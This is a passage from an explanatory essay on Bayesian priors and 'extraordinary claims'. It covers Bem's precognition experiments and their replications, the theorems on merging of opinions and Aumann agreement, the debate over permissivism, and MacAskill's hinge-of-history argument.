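Agreement between independent experiments can make a high sigma more convincing, as it did for the Higgs boson. ATLAS and CMS each reported five sigma in July 2012, from separate data and different detectors, and they found the new particle at similar rates. When CMS included some further types of decay, as it had planned to, its figure fell to 4.9 sigma, but physicists still accepted the discovery. A fault in one detector would not have produced the same signal in the other. OPERA's measurement of neutrinos that appeared to arrive early had no comparable support from a second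 set of clocks.

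## What did the precognition experiments show about evidence for an implausible claim?

In 2011, a leading journal of social psychology published evidence that people can sense the future. The psychologist Daryl Bem of Cornell University had run nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight gave statistically significant results. In *Feeling the Future*, Bem (2011) accepted that critics could demand "extraordinary" evidence because no theory explained the effect, but he objected to rejecting all the evidence in advance. He cited a survey of American professors in which 34% of psychologists and 2% of the other respondents called psychic phenomena impossible, which taken literally means a prior probability of zero.

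### Experiments in reverse order

Bem took well-known psychological effects and reversed the usual sequence, so that participants responded before the event that supposedly influenced them.

In the first experiment, 100 students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the side at random only after each guess, so students should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). With other pictures they were right 49.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance.

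The eighth experiment tested whether practising words helps people remember them even if the practice comes after the memory test. A hundred students saw 48 nouns and then typed as many as they could recall. A computer then picked 24 of the words at random for the students to practise. On average, they had recalled slightly more of the practised words than of the others (p = 0.029). The ninth experiment, with 50 students and extra practice, found a larger difference (p = 0.002).

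The other experiments tested whether students could avoid unpleasant pictures, and whether words or pictures they saw after making a judgment affected that judgment. Bem measured each effect by *d*, the average effect divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores. Bem's average *d* was 0.22, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

### How the assumed effect size changes the Bayes factor

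The journal also published a critique, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, in which Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) calculated Bayes factors for ten of Bem's tests. This required an assumption about how large the effect would be if precognition existed. They felt unqualified to make a specific one, so they used a standard default. Only one test favoured precognition by a factor above 3, three favoured chance by more than 3, and the other six hardly favoured either.

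Bem replied with two statisticians, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* They objected that the default gave a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 or more in either direction, and 6% to effects above 10. Effects in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3. They therefore assumed a bell curve centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect was no larger than 0.5 in either direction. The table gives both sets of factors, and those above 1 favour precognition.

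| Experiment | Participants | d | p (one-sided) | Factor with default | Factor with smaller effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding erotic pictures | 100 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.64 | 4.94 |
| 2. Avoiding unpleasant pictures | 150 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 1.05 | 3.45 |
| 3. Speed of judging pictures | 100 | 0.26 | 0.007 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| 4. Repeat of 3 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.014 | 0.58 | 1.76 |
| 5. Getting used to pictures | 100 | 0.22 | 0.014 | 0.88 | 2.74 |
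| 6. Repeat of 5, with erotic pictures added | 150 | 0.20 | 0.009 | 1.10 | 3.78 |
| 7. Getting bored with pictures | 200 | 0.09 | 0.096 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 8. Recalling words | 100 | 0.19 | 0.029 | 0.47 | 1.62 |
| 9. Repeat of 8, with extra practice | 50 | 0.42 | 0.002 | 5.88 | 10.12 |
| All nine, multiplied | | | | 0.63 | 13,669 |

The same data therefore count slightly against precognition or very strongly for it, depending on the prior. If the default prior keeps its shape but is narrowed so that 90% of it lies within 0.5, the combined Bayes factor is 1,964.

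The first experiment shows why the assumption matters so much. With a bell-curve approximation, the likelihood ratio for an effect of exactly d against chance is e^(25.1d − 50d²). The data favour an effect of 0.1 over chance by about 7 to 1 and an effect of 0.25 by about 23 to 1. They barely distinguish an effect of 0.5 from chance, and they favour chance over an effect of 0.8 by roughly 100,000 to 1. The default puts most of its weight on effects that Bem's results practically rule out, which lowers the average likelihood ratio, as in the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox.

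Bem and his co-authors were right on this point, because nobody expected precognition to be a large effect. But their combined Bayes factor also has a weakness. They multiplied nine separate factors, each calculated from the same initial assumption about the size of the effect, without using what the earlier experiments had shown about it. Two other psychologists showed how misleading this can be with the default assumption by simulating four experiments with a true effect of 0.2. Multiplying the four factors gave odds of about 11 to 1 against the effect, but pooling the data gave 54 to 1 in favour.

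These two psychologists then combined Bem's experiments, assuming that the effect was the same size in each. They left out experiments 5 to 7 because they thought it unclear which direction of effect precognition would predict. Their factors in favour of precognition were 3.23 for neutral material, 1.57 for erotic pictures and about 40 for other emotional material. A factor of 40 should move a reader who starts at a million to one against precognition to 25,000 to one against. They thought this factor deserved notice but fell far short of what such a claim needs.

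### A prior of 10⁻²⁰

Wagenmakers and colleagues illustrated the maxim with a prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ for precognition. They argued for a low prior because nobody knows how a brain could receive information from the future, and because casinos make money, which would be hard to explain if gamblers could predict results. They calculated that a gambler who could predict the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting ten at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million. With their prior, even a perfect experiment whose results were 19 times as likely if precognition exists as if it doesn't would raise its probability only to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

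Bem and colleagues complained that an extreme sceptic can always choose a prior low enough to outweigh any realistic data. In a version of their analysis that counted only effects in the predicted direction, a reader would need a prior for precognition of 10⁻⁸ or lower to remain about 95% sure that it doesn't exist.

A prior of 10⁻²⁰ is hard to defend as a real opinion, but someone who held it could still be persuaded by evidence. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that about 2,000 participants who performed like those in Bem's first experiment would produce a Bayes factor of about 10²⁴, enough to overcome even that prior. They added that the experiment would have to be entirely free of exploration and done with the utmost care.

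That condition matters more than the number of participants, because the chance of a hidden flaw limits what the result can prove, as it did with Mrs Stewart's card guesses. Bem wrote that readers with a low prior might more logically suspect a hidden flaw than believe in precognition, and he kept his experiments and statistics simple for that reason.

### How ordinary methods could produce such results

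The critics suspected flexible analysis, not fraud. Bem's first experiment included erotic, neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and only the erotic ones appeared to show precognition. By chance alone, the best of five such comparisons will reach p = 0.01 about 5% of the time. Wagenmakers and colleagues suspected that if the result had been different, Bem would have changed his story to fit it. In a guide to writing articles, Bem had advised psychologists to examine their data from every angle and "go on a fishing expedition for something".

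Bem's defenders could point out that four of the nine experiments repeated others in the set. He had also described some findings that he first left out, including a small experiment that gave chance results. But *Failing the Future* notes that the effects in the table tended to be larger where there were fewer participants, which suggests that Bem may have decided when to stop after seeing the data. A researcher who stops at the first significant result will stop early when luck makes the effect look large. Bem wrote that he had set a minimum of 100 participants or sessions for every experiment, but the ninth had only 50 participants and 25 control sessions.

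Flexible analysis can make eight successes in nine experiments much weaker evidence for precognition. If precognition doesn't exist and each experiment has a 5% chance of a significant result, the probability that at least eight succeed is about one in three billion. If flexible analysis raises each chance to 50%, the probability is one in 51, and eight successes can't favour precognition by more than 51 to 1. Nobody knows the true chance for Bem's experiments, and 50% may be too high, but a reader can't rely on the one-in-three-billion figure without being confident that the chance was close to 5%.

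Switching to Bayes factors doesn't solve this problem. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* accepts that selective reporting can distort a Bayes factor just as it distorts a p-value.

### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Bem had asked other researchers to repeat his work and offered them his software. In *Failing the Future* (2012), Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French reported three attempts to repeat Bem's ninth experiment, each with 50 participants. The effect sizes were 0.01, −0.22 and −0.04.

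In *Correcting the Past* (2012), Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues ran seven versions of the two recall experiments with 3,289 participants, most of them online volunteers. One version gave a significant result, but together the data favoured chance by about 70 to 1 under the default prior that Bem had criticised. To check that online participants were paying attention, the team also had 69 people practise the words before the test, and 68 of them recalled more of the practised words. When the researchers combined all the experiments of this kind that they could use, the average effect was 0.04. It was 0.29 in Bem's own two experiments and 0.02 in everyone else's. They tested several possible reasons for the differences between studies, including whether the experimenters expected to find precognition. The only one that made a significant difference was whether Bem had run the experiment.

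Bem and three co-authors reached the opposite conclusion in *Feeling the future*, a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) with the same title as his original article. It covered 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries. *From Discovery to Justification*, an article on research methods, quotes the meta-analysis's average effect of 0.09 and its Bayes factor of 5.1 billion in favour of precognition. At face value, that factor would raise even Jaynes's prior for telepathy, one in ten billion, to about one in three.

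Wagenmakers and colleagues had warned in 2011 that such a total might only show that some of the experiments shared the same faults. Combining 90 studies makes luck a very poor explanation, but it doesn't correct for biased analysis or for unsuccessful studies that nobody published. Wagenmakers and colleagues quoted the chemist George Price, who had written in 1955 that a thousand experiments would not impress him but "just one good experiment" would.

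### An experiment that believers and sceptics designed together

The Transparent Psi Project tried to supply that experiment. In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) describe how 15 supporters and 14 opponents of Bem's interpretation agreed on a design for repeating his first experiment. Bem took part. The panel fixed the analysis in advance and required four statistical tests to give the same answer before the project could declare a result. One test used the assumption about effect sizes that Bem, Utts and Johnson had proposed.

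The project also guarded against error and fraud during the experiment. The software sent every response straight to a public archive that recorded any later change. Experimenters had to film a practice session to show they could follow the instructions, and outside auditors checked the software and data. Ten laboratories took part. One laboratory leader, Patrizio Tressoldi, was a co-author of Bem's meta-analysis and scored 23 out of 36 on a questionnaire about belief in the paranormal.

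The 2,115 participants made 37,836 guesses about erotic pictures and were right 49.89% of the time. All four tests supported chance.

How strongly this counts against precognition again depends on the size of the effect. The data favour chance over Bem's hit rate of about 53.1% by more than 10³³ to 1, over a hit rate of 51% by about 10,000 to 1, and over a hit rate of 50.2% by only about 2 to 1. Kekecs and colleagues acknowledge that their design could miss an extremely small effect. But even if such an effect existed, Bem's original results would still be mostly luck or bias.

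Larger experiments have followed. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) used the same procedures in three studies with 26,483 participants. They also ran control sessions in which a random event generator made the guesses, to check whether the equipment was biased.

In the researchers' first study, the hit rate for erotic pictures was 49.48%, slightly below chance. They then predicted a rate below 50% and tested this with 127,000 new trials. The rate was 49.65% (p = 0.013), so the prediction succeeded. A third study, with 217,800 trials, found 50.07%.

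The second result was surprising, but it can favour a below-chance hit rate over chance by at most about 22 to 1, which is far too little to establish a claim this improbable. The third study favours chance over a rate of 49.65% by more than 1,000 to 1, so it outweighs the second. Walleczek and colleagues say they have not found the source of the anomaly but think a false positive is more plausible than a psychic effect.

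Researchers have also failed to confirm related claims. *A preregistered multi-lab replication of Maier et al. (2014, Exp. 4)* tested whether people can avoid unpleasant pictures before a computer selects them. With 2,004 participants, the data favoured chance by 4.38 to 1.

### What the experiments revealed about psychology

Many psychologists concluded that their own methods were at fault. *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False* recounts that Bem's article persuaded very few scientists but made them distrust how psychologists run experiments, because he had used tools common in social psychology. Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018) puts more of the blame on Bem and attributes his results to questionable research practices. Wagenmakers and colleagues had been more lenient, writing that he followed the field's implicit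 rules and presented many more studies than journals usually require.

Their argument makes good use of the low prior. If doctors give a medical test only to people they know to be healthy, every positive result is a false alarm, so counting the positives shows how often the test goes wrong. Similarly, someone who is almost certain that precognition doesn't exist can treat Bem's experiments as a check on psychological methods. Eight positive results out of nine suggest that those methods produce far too many false alarms.

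A believer in precognition would not accept this reasoning, since it assumes that the results were false. The replications give the believer a better reason to accept the conclusion, because the effect disappeared when researchers removed the opportunities for flexible analysis and selective reporting.

Flexible analysis has greater consequences for ordinary claims than for precognition. Suppose a psychologist tests a reasonable hypothesis with a prior of 20%. If a true hypothesis gives a significant result 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability of the hypothesis to 80%. If flexible analysis lets false hypotheses give significant results half the time, the ratio can't exceed 2, and the probability rises to at most 33%. Readers would rarely notice the difference, because the hypothesis sounded sensible from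 the start.

### Does the maxim protect accepted views?

Deming objects that anyone can use the maxim against any claim the majority doubts, which suggests that it creates a double standard. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* similarly asks, about Bem's work, whether a sceptic would need more evidence to change their mind than to keep their present belief.

A sceptic can accept evidence for an ordinary claim and reject equally strong evidence for precognition without applying a double standard. Suppose two experiments each have a likelihood ratio of 16. One supports a memory technique that a reader gives even odds, and the other supports precognition, which the same reader puts at 1 to a million. The technique's odds rise to 16 to 1, while precognition's rise only to 1 to 62,500, even though the reader has given both experiments the same weight. Precognition would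 need a likelihood ratio of 16 million to end up as probable as the technique, because its starting odds were a million times lower.

Giving the second experiment a ratio of 2 merely because precognition sounds absurd would be a double standard. It would count the absurdity twice, once in the prior and again in the evidence. A reader may lower the ratio only for reasons that concern the experiment, such as opportunities for flexible analysis, and must lower it equally for a memory experiment with the same faults.

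By this test, psychologists had a double standard before 2011. They had accepted ordinary findings based on methods they attacked once Bem used them. It was reasonable to check his results first, since a very surprising result is more likely to come from a mistake. But once they had found the faults, they could not reasonably keep trusting other studies that shared them. Wagenmakers and colleagues avoided this inconsistency by recommending stricter methods for all of psychology.

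Deming's complaint is also justified when critics invoke the maxim without giving any reason for a low prior. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave reasons that others can examine and dispute, such as the profits of casinos. Deming's example, the hypothesis of a prehistoric impact in North America, doesn't conflict with any such evidence, since comets and asteroids are known to have hit the Earth at other times. The hypothesis may be wrong, but it needs far less evidence than precognition does, and most experts' doubts about it don't show how much less.

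The Transparent Psi Project's panel guarded against both kinds of unfairness by setting the same threshold for each side before anyone had seen the data. Every Bayes factor had to exceed 25 in favour of either chance or precognition.

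## Does shared evidence bring people with different priors together?

The supporters and critics of precognition who designed the Transparent Psi Project agreed beforehand on what would count as strong evidence. They could still have disagreed about precognition afterwards, because they started with different priors.

Accepting the same evidence can even move two people's credences further apart. Suppose Ruth and Tom disagree about whether a fish that biologists believe extinct survives in a remote lake. Ruth's prior is 1 in 10 and Tom's is 1 in 10,000. A test finds the fish's DNA in the water, and both accept that this result is 100 times as probable if the fish is there as if it isn't. Ruth's odds rise from 1:9 to 100:9, or about 92%. Tom's rise from 1:9,999 to 100:9,999, or about 1%. Their credences were about 10 percentage points apart before the test and are about 91 points apart after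 it.

### A constant gap

Evidence with a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to everyone's log odds. If we subtract Tom's log odds from Ruth's, that amount cancels:

**log (Ruth's posterior odds) − log (Tom's posterior odds) = log (Ruth's prior odds) − log (Tom's prior odds)**

Ruth's odds start out 1,111 times as high as Tom's, a gap of 10.1 bits, and that ratio stays the same whatever the test results are. The table shows what happens if further independent tests are also positive.

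| Positive tests | Ruth | Tom | Gap in percentage points | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.01% | 10 | 10.1 |
| One | 92% | 1% | 91 | 10.1 |
| Two | 99.9% | 50% | 50 | 10.1 |
| Three | 99.999% | 99% | 1 | 10.1 |

After three tests, Ruth and Tom agree for most purposes because the evidence has swamped both priors. Near certainty, a gap of ten bits is only the difference between 99% and 99.999%. Tom still thinks a mistake is about 1,100 times as likely as Ruth does, which would matter if they were selling insurance against one.

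Convincing both people takes as much favourable evidence as the more sceptical one needs. A likelihood ratio of 171 is enough to make Ruth 95% sure that the fish survives, but Tom needs a ratio of about 190,000. Tom is already below 5%, so bringing both of them below 5% only takes evidence that is about twice as probable if the fish is extinct as if it survives.

### What the convergence theorems promise

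According to several theorems, different priors eventually stop mattering, which *Essays on Learning and Induction* calls the "washing out" of priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known of these theorems in 1962. It concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of data. If neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other thinks possible, both are certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink towards zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the result as agreement among rational people who are "not too opinionated".

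The condition about zeros applies to the long run as well as to any finite set of data. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 50% of the time, and another is certain that it does so 60% of the time. Both accept that any finite sequence of tosses could happen, so neither ever sees anything they had thought impossible. But each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects, and they will go on predicting 50% and 60% forever. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, shows that in such cases the distance between the two people's forecasts of the whole future sequence stays at its maximum however much data arrives.

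People whose forecasts merge can also still disagree about what explains the data. The forum post *Aumann’s Agreement Revisited* gives an example based on Mrs Stewart's card guesses. One reader gives telepathy a prior of one in a million and a faulty experiment a prior of 10%. Another gives telepathy 2% and a faulty experiment 0.5%. Her score rules out luck for both. The first reader ends up at about 1 in 100,000 for telepathy and the second at 80%. They now make the same prediction about her next thousand guesses in that laboratory, so more guesses of the same kind will never bring them closer to agreement.

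In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a theorem that covers explanations, for hypotheses stated in a formal language. They assumed that the observations can distinguish any two ways the world could be. Each person is then certain that their credence in every hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This requires people to agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each hypothesis makes the data. If they do, and each observation adds some evidence for the truth on average, the total evidence grows without limit while the gap between their log odds stays the same.

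All these results concern an infinite amount of data. John Earman complains in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that they guarantee nothing by any given date. QuantEcon's simulation of a coin shows how slow merging can be. A sceptic initially expects about 11% heads and an optimist about 89%. The coin actually lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, including 386 heads, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But the optimist sees about a 62% chance that the coin's long-run rate of heads is above 64.1%, while the sceptic sees about a 38% chance. That difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to one percentage point would take roughly 340,000 tosses.

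The guarantee of convergence also depends on the priors. The theorems show that Bayesians are certain they will converge on the truth, not that they will in fact do so. Belot (2013) considers the problem of working out, one digit at a time, whether an endless string of binary digits represents a rational number. Any Bayesian would never settle on the right answer for infinitely many strings, but their prior gives those strings a combined probability of zero.

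Some philosophers turn the theorems into a rule for choosing priors. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) traces this idea to the statistician David Freedman, who proposed in 1963 that posteriors should converge on the truth in a specified way. Under the rule, one first considers which posteriors one ought to reach, then chooses priors that would lead to them. This gives a good reason to reject a prior of zero for telepathy, but it doesn't help Ruth and Tom, because both their priors would lead to the truth if the tests continued.

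### The same warning, three reactions

Ruth and Tom agreed about how reliable the DNA test was. Jaynes showed in his textbook that when people trust a source to different degrees, the same report can move their beliefs further apart, even if they all reason correctly. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* works through his example.

Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say this if the drug were unsafe, but disagree about how likely he would be to say it if the drug were safe. Mr A, who trusts him, puts that probability at 1%, Mr B at 30%, and Mr C, who thinks Mr N is a troublemaker, at 99%.

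| Viewer | Prior that the drug is unsafe | Probability of the warning if the drug is safe | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | 10% | 1% | 100 | 92% |
| Mr B | 90% | 30% | 3.3 | 97% |
| Mr C | 10% | 99% | 1.01 | 10.1% |

All three men learned that Mr N had called the drug unsafe, and each had to compare that with his own hypotheses about how Mr N could be wrong. Mr A and Mr B, who started 80 percentage points apart, now nearly agree. Mr A and Mr C started with the same opinion of the drug but are now 82 points apart.

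A commenter on *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* asks whether opinions about a source's honesty should also converge. Mr A's and Mr C's opinions of Mr N could converge if they both checked whether his earlier warnings had been right. The warning itself barely brings them closer together. Suppose a dishonest Mr N would give it whether or not it was true, while an honest one would give it only if it was true. Mr A's probability that Mr N is dishonest then rises from 1% to 9%, and Mr C's from 99% to 99.9%.

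The same commenter points out that all three viewers moved in the same direction, so the example doesn't explain why people sometimes move in opposite directions. Adding a viewer who distrusts Mr N would let it do so. Suppose a fourth viewer starts with a 10% probability that the drug is unsafe, but suspects that a rival manufacturer pays Mr N to attack good drugs. If this viewer thinks Mr N would give the warning 90% of the time about a safe drug and only 50% of the time about an unsafe one, hearing it lowers that probability to about 6%.

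Jaynes thought scientists reach agreement faster than political opponents do because scientists trust one another's reports. He wrote that hundreds of experiments were reported every month and only about one in a decade turned out to be wrong. Few psychologists would accept that figure for their own field after the failed replications of Bem's work.

### Can people agree to disagree?

People can also learn from one another's opinions. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for a claim are *common knowledge*, then those posteriors are equal. Having the same priors means assigning the same probabilities beforehand to every possibility, including what each of them might learn, and not just to the claim. Mr A and Mr C had the same prior for the drug being unsafe but different priors for Mr N's honesty, so the theorem doesn't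 apply to them. Common knowledge means that both know the two posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. Two people can reach it by telling each other their posteriors, if they trust each other.

Aumann illustrates this with two people who consider every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. If one sees heads and the other tails, the first gives the next toss a 2/3 probability of heads and the second gives it 1/3. When they announce these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both change to 1/2. If each might have tossed the coin several times, 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail, so they may have to keep revising and announcing their probabilities until the figures match.

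The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge. This set divides into cells, one for each thing the first person might have learned. Her credence is common knowledge, so it must be the same number, q, in every cell. The probability of the claim given the whole set is an average over the cells, so it is also q. By the same argument, the second person's credence equals the probability of the claim given the whole set. They have the same priors, so their credences must be equal.

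The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Econlib quotes, explain that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. The theorem works because people can learn from each other's opinions in this way. But Ruth and Tom have seen the same DNA test, so when Ruth says "92%" and Tom says "1%", neither learns anything new about the lake. Their opinions differ because their priors do, so the theorem, which assumes that priors are the same, doesn't apply to them.

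Agreement also fails when people don't fully trust each other's reasoning. In another example from *Aumann's Agreement Revisited*, two people learn the result of a coin toss from separate instruments that are each right 99% of the time, and the instruments give opposite results. If the two trusted each other completely, both would end at 50%. But suppose each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is irrational and would have given the opposite answer anyway. After they compare results, each raises the probability that their own answer is wrong from 1% to only 4.6%. The probability each gives to the other being irrational rises from 20% to 93%.

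Aumann recognised both limits. His assumption that people share a prior follows John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann remarked that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He thought this evidence inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases.

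### Does the evidence allow only one answer?

Philosophers discuss Harsanyi's idea under the name *Uniqueness*, the thesis that any body of evidence allows only one rational credence in any given claim. *Permissivists* think the same evidence sometimes allows more than one.

Roger White defended Uniqueness in 2005 by arguing that if the evidence allowed a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, weighing it would be no better than taking a pill that produces one of those beliefs at random. Greco and Hedden's *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* (2016) adds that we call beliefs rational partly to decide whose opinions to adopt. If two conflicting opinions could both be rational on the same evidence, calling an opinion rational would be a poor guide to whether we should adopt it.

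Thomas Kelly, in *Online Papers*, describes his article "Evidence Can Be Permissive" as a reply to White. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) gives a fuller case for permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Schoenfield borrows an example from Gideon Rosen, in which palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, apparently without any of them being irrational. A defender of Uniqueness, which denies permissivism, could say that their evidence must differ because no two people have had the same experiences. Schoenfield replies that the relevant evidence is in books and papers they can all read. If small differences in experience counted, a philosopher might have better evidence about dinosaurs than a palaeontologist because she had visited more grocery stores in Ohio.

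She also asks what could make one exact number the right credence that there are more than 300 elephants. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find rules that would determine such numbers.

She answers White's pill argument by saying that people hold different *epistemic standards*, which for a Bayesian are their prior and conditional probabilities. People expect their own standards to lead them to the truth, but they don't expect a random pill to do so. They can therefore admit that someone else's standards are reasonable without treating their own beliefs as arbitrary.

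The elephant example is a good argument against a single exact number, but it doesn't show that rational people could differ by a factor of a thousand, as Ruth and Tom do. The example of the palaeontologists would show that if none of them has made a mistake. That is hard to check, and a defender of Uniqueness will say that some of them have.

If Uniqueness is true, whether a claim is extraordinary depends on the evidence and not on who is judging it, so if two people have the same evidence and only one finds the claim extraordinary, at least one of them is wrong. But Uniqueness alone isn't enough to determine which one, and nobody has a general method for calculating the right prior. Someone who invokes the maxim must still argue that the claim is improbable.

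If permissivism is true, a Catholic and an atheist could disagree about whether a reported healing miracle is extraordinary without either being irrational. Each could use the maxim to judge how much evidence they need before changing their own mind, but the atheist couldn't use it to show that the Catholic already believes too much.

Permissivists can still criticise priors. Someone who knows only that a condition affects one person in a million would be unreasonable to give Fred a 50% chance of having it. Permissivists and their opponents disagree mainly about claims for which no such base rate is available.

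Permissivism also leaves open what people should do when someone equally well informed disagrees with them. According to Jackson and LaFore's overview of the subject, David Christensen thinks people should become less confident, while Kelly thinks they need not.

### Extraordinary to whom?

On the Bayesian reading, a claim is extraordinary only relative to a prior, much as a place is nearby only relative to another place. A person's prior depends on what they already know and, if permissivists are right, on the standards they bring to it. After one DNA test, the claim that the fish has survived is still extraordinary for Tom but not for Ruth.

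Different priors do little harm when they come only from different information. A doctor who knows that Fred's mother had the condition will be less surprised by his positive test than a stranger would be, but she can remove the difference by telling the stranger. They also do little harm when people can get enough evidence to satisfy the most sceptical among them. Villagers and scholars in eighteenth-century France had very different priors for stones falling from the sky, but the difference stopped mattering once anyone could examine the fragments. People who still disagree about a claim can work together if they accept the same likelihood ratio, because they will agree on which experiment to do next.

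Different priors cause trouble when no base rate is available, when the evidence is weak or comes from sources that only one side trusts, and when people must act before more evidence arrives. Each side can then apply the maxim correctly and still find the other's claim extraordinary. More discussion may not help, as forecasters found when they argued about the risk of an AI catastrophe. If Ruth and Tom had to decide after the first test whether to stop a dam that would destroy the lake, one of them would give the claim a 92% probability and the other 1%.

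## Is it extraordinary to claim that we live at the most influential time in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He thought that if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. The philosopher William MacAskill applied the maxim to this idea in a forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and in a longer paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), which became a book chapter in 2022. In the post, he wrote that it would be "an extraordinary coincidence" if the most influential time in history were now, and that we lack the extraordinary evidence needed to believe it.

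The question matters to people who want to improve the distant future. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so they might do more good by investing their money and leaving it to their successors, unless the present offers unusually good opportunities. MacAskill therefore calls a time more *influential* the more good a person living then can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. A decisive century would not be influential in this sense if nobody living in it could change the outcome or knew how to.

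He describes two views that would make the present the most influential time in history. One is that we live in a "time of perils", a phrase from Carl Sagan. On this view, humanity can now destroy itself but will become much safer if it survives the next few centuries. The other view, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that whoever controls the first superhuman AI, or the AI itself, could permanently set the world's values.

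### A random person from all of history

MacAskill takes his prior from Bostrom's *self-sampling assumption*, under which people should, before considering any evidence, treat themselves as randomly chosen from everyone who will ever live. If there are n such people, the prior probability of being among the m most influential is m/n. By the same rule, a random person in the UK has a 1,000 in 66.4 million chance of being one of its 1,000 strongest people.

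If humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people might follow us. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would be 10⁻¹⁸. If only a hundred trillion people followed us, the prior would be one in 100 million, and raising it to one in ten would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 million. MacAskill says a clinical trial with a p-value of 0.05 has a Bayes factor of around 3, and he doubts that informal arguments about the future deserve much more weight than a good trial.

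The prior resembles the leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle*, but MacAskill also gives a reason to distrust the evidence. He calls the claim that we live at the most influential time "fishy" because bad reasoning would often lead to it. People notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of distant ones, and those who want action to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate. The Chinese philosopher Li Si made a similar claim more than 2,000 years ago, when he told his ruler that their chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

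MacAskill guesses that about one century in a hundred would seem to its inhabitants like the most influential one even though it wasn't. This error rate caps the likelihood ratio at 100. He counts centuries instead of people and starts from a prior of 1 in 100,000, so the evidence can raise the probability only to about 1 in 1,000.

### What if this century is the last?

To get the post's prior, MacAskill estimated that civilisation would last a million centuries on average. He divided one by that number, then multiplied the result by ten because people in later centuries have less of the future left to affect.

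William Kiely, a commenter, showed what was wrong with this method. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The average is about 900 centuries, so the method gives this century a prior of 0.11%, or 1.1% after multiplying by ten. But if humanity dies out this century, no later century can be more influential. The prior that this century is more influential than any later one must therefore be at least 10%. The correct figure is

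0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 10.09%

In March 2020, MacAskill added a correction to the post, saying he had stated the prior wrongly. He now assessed a narrower claim, that this is the most influential century *and* that an enormous future lies ahead. In Kiely's example, only the second term counts towards this claim, which lowers the prior to 0.09%.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill's definition changes the subject. Parfit thought the present was the hinge because humanity's survival was in doubt. But under MacAskill's definition, someone who knew that we lived at the hinge would have no reason to worry about extinction this century, because living at the hinge would imply a long future.

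Mogensen suggests assuming only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The prior then depends on the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people, which can be far larger than one divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's 10⁻¹⁸.

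MacAskill set short futures aside because people who care about the long term can accomplish little in them. Kiely replied that a future might be short only because people failed to prevent a catastrophe they could have prevented, in which case they had enormous influence and didn't use it. This reply seems right, since someone deciding whether to work against extinction can't assume that humanity will survive. But the reply applies only to risks that people can reduce.

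### Priors that favour early times

The philosopher Toby Ord agreed, in the discussion of the post, that the evidence probably couldn't overcome MacAskill's prior, but he rejected the prior itself. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so an early event rules out a later one. If the chance is 1% per century, the event has a 1% probability of happening in the first century but only a 0.37% probability of happening in the hundredth, because it may well have happened already.

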